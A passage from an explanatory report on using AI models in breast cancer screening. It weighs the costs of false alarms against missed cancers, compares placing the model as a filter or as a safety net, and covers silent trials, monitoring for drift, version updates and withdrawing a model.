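The first step can determine the result before anyone collects data. If a screening service counts only the cancers its readers now find, a safety net will look worthless because any extra cancers it finds won't count. A longer follow-up also lowers measured sensitivity, as it did in the British simulation by Kelly and colleagues.

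### Pricing the errors

The costs can be compared by expressing them in human readings. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, price a reading in the British programme at £25.11, an ultrasound scan at £68 and a biopsy at £373 to £400. A false alarm that ends with an ultrasound therefore costs about as much as 3 readings, and one that also needs a biopsy costs about as much as 18.

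A service short of radiologists may prefer to count their time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute for a reading in Norway and 60 minutes for assessing a recalled woman, so a false alarm takes as much time as 60 readings. Replacing one of two readers with AI saves one minute per woman, so one extra recall for every 60 women would cancel the saving.

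The harm from a miss is much harder to value. The lower American compensation figure that Ahsen and colleagues used equals the cost of about 4,500 readings. In Hill and Roadevin's simulation, replacing one reader with a model finds 219 more cancers per 100,000 women invited, and the women gain 19 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in total. At the British threshold of £20,000 per QALY, each extra cancer found is worth about £1,700, or 70 readings, before any change in treatment costs. But the same simulation has 39 fewer deaths from breast cancer. If each of those deaths would have taken away ten healthy years, each extra cancer found would be worth about 1,400 readings. Discounting, which gives later years less weight, may explain part of the gap. An operator should therefore test a range of values and find where the best position changes.

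### The cost comparison

In the running example, with 10,000 mammograms and 100 cancers, suppose a false alarm costs ten readings.

| Arrangement | Readings | Cost of false alarms | Cost before misses | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 10,000 | 4,950 | 14,950 | 15 |
| Model as filter | 2,070 | 990 | 3,060 | 23.5 |
| Model as safety net | 11,895 | 5,890 | 17,785 | 3.5 |

The safety net costs 14,725 readings more than the filter and misses about 20 fewer cancers (19.975 before rounding). Dividing the first number by the second gives the break-even price:

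14,725 ÷ 19.975 = 737 readings per miss

If a miss costs less than that, the filter is the cheapest of the three arrangements. If it costs more, the safety net is the cheapest. The reader alone is never the cheapest, because it is cheaper than the filter only if a miss costs more than about 1,400 readings, and cheaper than the safety net only if a miss costs less than about 250. Including the price of the model doesn't change this, because Hill and Roadevin put the licence and running costs at £5.91 per screen, less than a quarter of the cost of a reading.

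Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Filter is cheaper than safety net if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | 737 readings |
| False alarm costs 60 readings | 1,964 |
| Moderately dependent errors | 1,027 |
| Greatest possible dependence | 2,391 |
| Prevalence 0.5% | 1,481 |
| Prevalence 2% | 365 |
| Prevalence 30% | 19 |

Dependent errors favour the filter, as in the earlier error counts, and so does lower prevalence. Halving the number of cancers halves the difference in misses but hardly changes the difference in work, so avoiding each miss takes about twice as much extra work. The reader alone never has the lowest cost in these cases.

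The best choice depends as much on which arrangements are compared as on how errors are weighted. Full arbitration misses 4.8 cancers and comes to about 14,430 readings before misses are counted. If a false alarm counts as ten readings and errors are independent, it has the lowest total of the four arrangements when a miss counts as between about 610 and 2,630 readings. An operator who compared only the filter and the safety net would overlook it.

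Hill and Roadevin's own comparison also favours less human reading. Over a lifetime of screening, using the model alone saved £160 per woman invited, and replacing one reader saved £31. Adding the model to two readers cost £73 more, or about £317,000 for each QALY gained. The saving from using the model alone is much more certain than its effect on health, which had a 95% interval from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman to a gain of 0.00094. AI can raise screening costs when human reading is cheap. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the cost analysis described earlier, includes a scenario in which an outside company reads the mammograms for €4.80 per examination. In that scenario, the AI strategy raised screening costs by €31,752, although it still saved money once cancer treatment was included.

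### Running the model unseen

The error rates in such a calculation should come from the operator's own cases. Regulatory approval is a weak substitute. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found that, of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model scores new cases in the setting where it would be used, but decision-makers don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* treats this as a separate phase between laboratory testing and clinical use. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how teams run these trials and what they measure.

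A few weeks are enough to test the threshold and the computer systems. In the silent run at 12 London sites described earlier, Kelly and colleagues required the model's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations to be less than 2.5 times the usual number. After they raised the threshold, the model recalled 6.7% of women at one service and 10% at the other, while the first reader recalled 4.7% at both. One correction was therefore not enough at the second service.

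Silent running also exposes faults unrelated to accuracy. In Aberdeen, the images that never reached the model were lost because a session timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity. De Vries and colleagues found that this affected 29% of the women.

### Counting errors jointly and simulating positions

Separate figures for the reader's accuracy and the model's accuracy don't show how many errors they share. The operator needs to sort the cases by both judgements. With independent errors, the running example gives:

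| | Both flag | Reader only | Model only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer (100) | 76.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Healthy women (9,900) | 99 | 396 | 1,881 | 7,524 |

These eight numbers are enough to simulate most positions. A filter recalls only the women whom both the reader and the model flag. A safety net recalls everyone the reader flags and sends the "model only" cases to a reviewer. Full arbitration sends both the "model only" and the "reader only" cases to a reviewer. Because the table contains real counts, the operator doesn't have to assume that the reader's and the model's errors are independent. The hardest count to get is cancers that neither flags, because only follow-up or an audit reveals them.

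One silent run can therefore test many arrangements, but the operator should name the main one in advance, as the Aberdeen team did when it tested 17. If an operator chose the best of 17 afterwards, that arrangement's measured performance would be partly due to luck. The same would be true of a threshold chosen and tested on the same cases.

### What simulation leaves out

The table records what people decided under the old arrangement, so it can't show how an arbiter will handle a new kind of disagreement. Kelly and colleagues simulated a Google model as second reader and estimated that it would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same model on records from 50,000 women at two of the same services, but had 22 readers arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it.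 Detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which could be chance.

The arbitrators overruled the model on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Before arbitration, the first reader and the model together had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, but only 9% were still flagged afterward. Some of these decisions were reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. Of the 84 cases in which experts had marked the true site of the cancer, the model marked the wrong place in 36. In another 24, though, it marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. The arbitrators knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, so results in live use could differ.

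People may also treat a model's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings by a model or by a person. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the model. A simulation that replaces a human reader's answers with the model's would not capture this difference. Attention can shift too, as in the German programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, where radiologists spent less time on examinations that the model had tagged as normal.

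The cost comparison assumes that a reader placed after the filter keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, but the Swedish experiment with a list in which half the cases were cancers suggests that both could change with the mix of cases.

### Launching in stages

A staged launch measures these responses before the whole service depends on them. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, outlines a two-phase audit for a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In shadow mode, the department counts the cases that radiologists missed and the model flagged, as a share of all confirmed cases. This share is the most that the model could add to detection. After launch, the department repeats the audit to see how much detection has improved.

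When a filter first goes live, readers can receive the shortened list while a different person reads the cases the model rejected, as a safeguard for women whose cancers it misses. The service then learns how readers handle the new mix of cases. If accuracy changes, the service can investigate why by randomly assigning cases to one of three lists: an ordinary list, a filtered list without scores, and a filtered list with scores. The difference between the first two shows the effect of the mix, and the difference between the two filtered lists shows the effect of seeing the model's scores.

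False alarms and workload can be measured early, but missed cancers take much longer to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 6% of healthy women, the service needs about 8,000 women in each group. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% takes about 250 cancers, or 25,000 women, in each group. A small first stage of testing can justify a larger second stage, but it can't show that the filter is safe.

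### What to monitor

Once the filter is in full use and nobody reads the mammograms it rejects, the service can no longer see which cancers the filter misses. A permanent random bypass preserves some of this information. Suppose 2% of rejected mammograms go to readers anyway, mixed into the ordinary list without a label. For every 10,000 women screened, the bypass would use about 160 of the 7,930 readings the filter saves. A service that screens 100,000 women a year would expect only two cancers among its bypassed cases, too few to detect a slight decline in the filter's performance. If the filter began to miss half of all cancers, the expected number would rise to ten. The bypass also supplies current human judgements on easy cases, which the service would otherwise stop collecting.

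A service needs to count right and wrong overrides separately to judge whether overriding helps. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration of the cases flagged by the first reader or the model removed about 3,860 false alarms but also dismissed 117 women with current or future cancers, or one for every 33 false alarms removed. If a false alarm counts as much as ten readings, this trade-off is worthwhile only when a miss counts as much as fewer than about 330 readings. Many of these cancers would have been found at the next screen, which makes missing them now less harmful. The total override rate doesn't show this trade-off, but it can give an early warning because it needs no follow-up. In the Royal College's illustration, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits prompts a review of the affected cases.

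Results for individual patient groups take longer to become reliable. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a service needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in a group to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Their two months of live data contained 73 cancers across all groups, so most services would have to pool results with others or wait years.

A model's performance can depend on the equipment as much as on the patient. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial model on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With a single threshold, the model flagged 23.5% of images from the Siemens machines but 5.0% of those from the Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images. A separate threshold for each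 machine reduced the share of all images flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the model still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers. The cancer counts are small, and the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so performance on new Philips images could be worse.

The service should also track the share of cases the model can't process, separately for each site and machine. If the share is steady, the service will always need human readers for those cases. A sudden rise usually points to a technical fault.

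Weekly figures vary a great deal, which makes gradual drift hard to see. Sahiner (2024), of the American medical-device regulator, tested detecting it with cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations until the total reaches an alarm limit. Suppose a model should flag 21% of cases, and the service ignores deviations of up to half a percentage point. If the model flags 22.5% every week, the chart rises by one point a week and reaches a limit of four in four weeks, even though no single week looks unusual.

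### What a new version changes

An update to the model can change its scores, so each new version needs a silent run alongside the old one. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. These included 737 cancers found at screening and 200 interval cancers diagnosed within two years.

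| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations scoring 1 | 14,347 | 10,563 |
| Examinations scoring 1–7 | 80,136 | 80,483 |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 1–7 | 32 | 10 |
| Examinations scoring 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 10 | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers scoring 10 | 90 | 89 |

The new version is better by the usual measure, with an AUC for screen-detected cancers of 0.976, up from 0.949. How much a service gains depends on where it uses the model. A filter that rejected scores of 1 to 7 would remove almost the same number of examinations with either version, but the new one would lose 10 cancers that radiologists had caught, compared with 32 for the old one. A cautious filter that rejected only scores of 1 would remove a quarter fewer examinations with the new version, unless somebody changed the threshold.

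On this evidence, a safety net that flagged scores of 10 would gain nothing. It would send reviewers about 400 more examinations that radiologists had not recalled but flag one fewer interval cancer. The net change is small because 23 interval cancers rose to a score of 10 while 24 fell below it. Among screen-detected cancers, 58 rose and 11 fell. Larsen and colleagues used images from one manufacturer's machines and did not check whether the model had marked the right place, so another service could see a different pattern.

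Updates to other equipment need the same test. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports that an upgrade to the mammography software at the Aberdeen centre tripled a model's recall rate. A new threshold brought the rate down from 47.7% to 13.0%.

### Changing the threshold, moving the model or withdrawing it

There is little evidence on how organisations handle these decisions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many recommendations about monitoring and retiring models but few direct studies of organisations doing either. The following rules therefore rest mainly on the cost comparison and the failures described above.

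A new threshold is the right fix when the model still ranks positive cases above negative ones as well as before but flags too many or too few cases. This happened in London and in Aberdeen after the software upgrade. The operator should also recalculate the threshold when prevalence or the consequences of an error change, even if the model is stable.

Moving the model makes sense when it still ranks cases well but its position makes poor use of its rankings or exposes the process to its mistakes. If the bypass shows that a filter misses too many cancers to justify the work it saves, the service can return the cases it removed to one reader and use the model as a second judge. If a safety net's reviewers find almost nothing, the model probably misses the same cases as the readers, which makes it a better candidate for filtering. If people accept an adviser's wrong answers as readily as its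 right ones, the model should give its answer only after they have recorded their own, or only to a separate reviewer. When people mostly reject correct advice, the operator should first check whether the model's explanations point to the wrong evidence.

An operator must withdraw a model when no threshold gives acceptable results, but it can limit the withdrawal to one machine or group of patients. Blum and colleagues consider this for devices like the Philips one. The operator should also suspend a filter if its bypass or follow-up stops working, because nobody could then detect its misses, or if the supplier installs a new version without allowing a test. The Royal College lists temporary suspension among the possible responses to a fall in sensitivity. A service can switch off a safety net the same day and return to its usual accuracy, but if it switched off the filter in the running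 example, people would have to read nearly five times as many mammograms. An operator that can't find enough extra readers at short notice can't practically withdraw the filter, so it should arrange for them before the launch.
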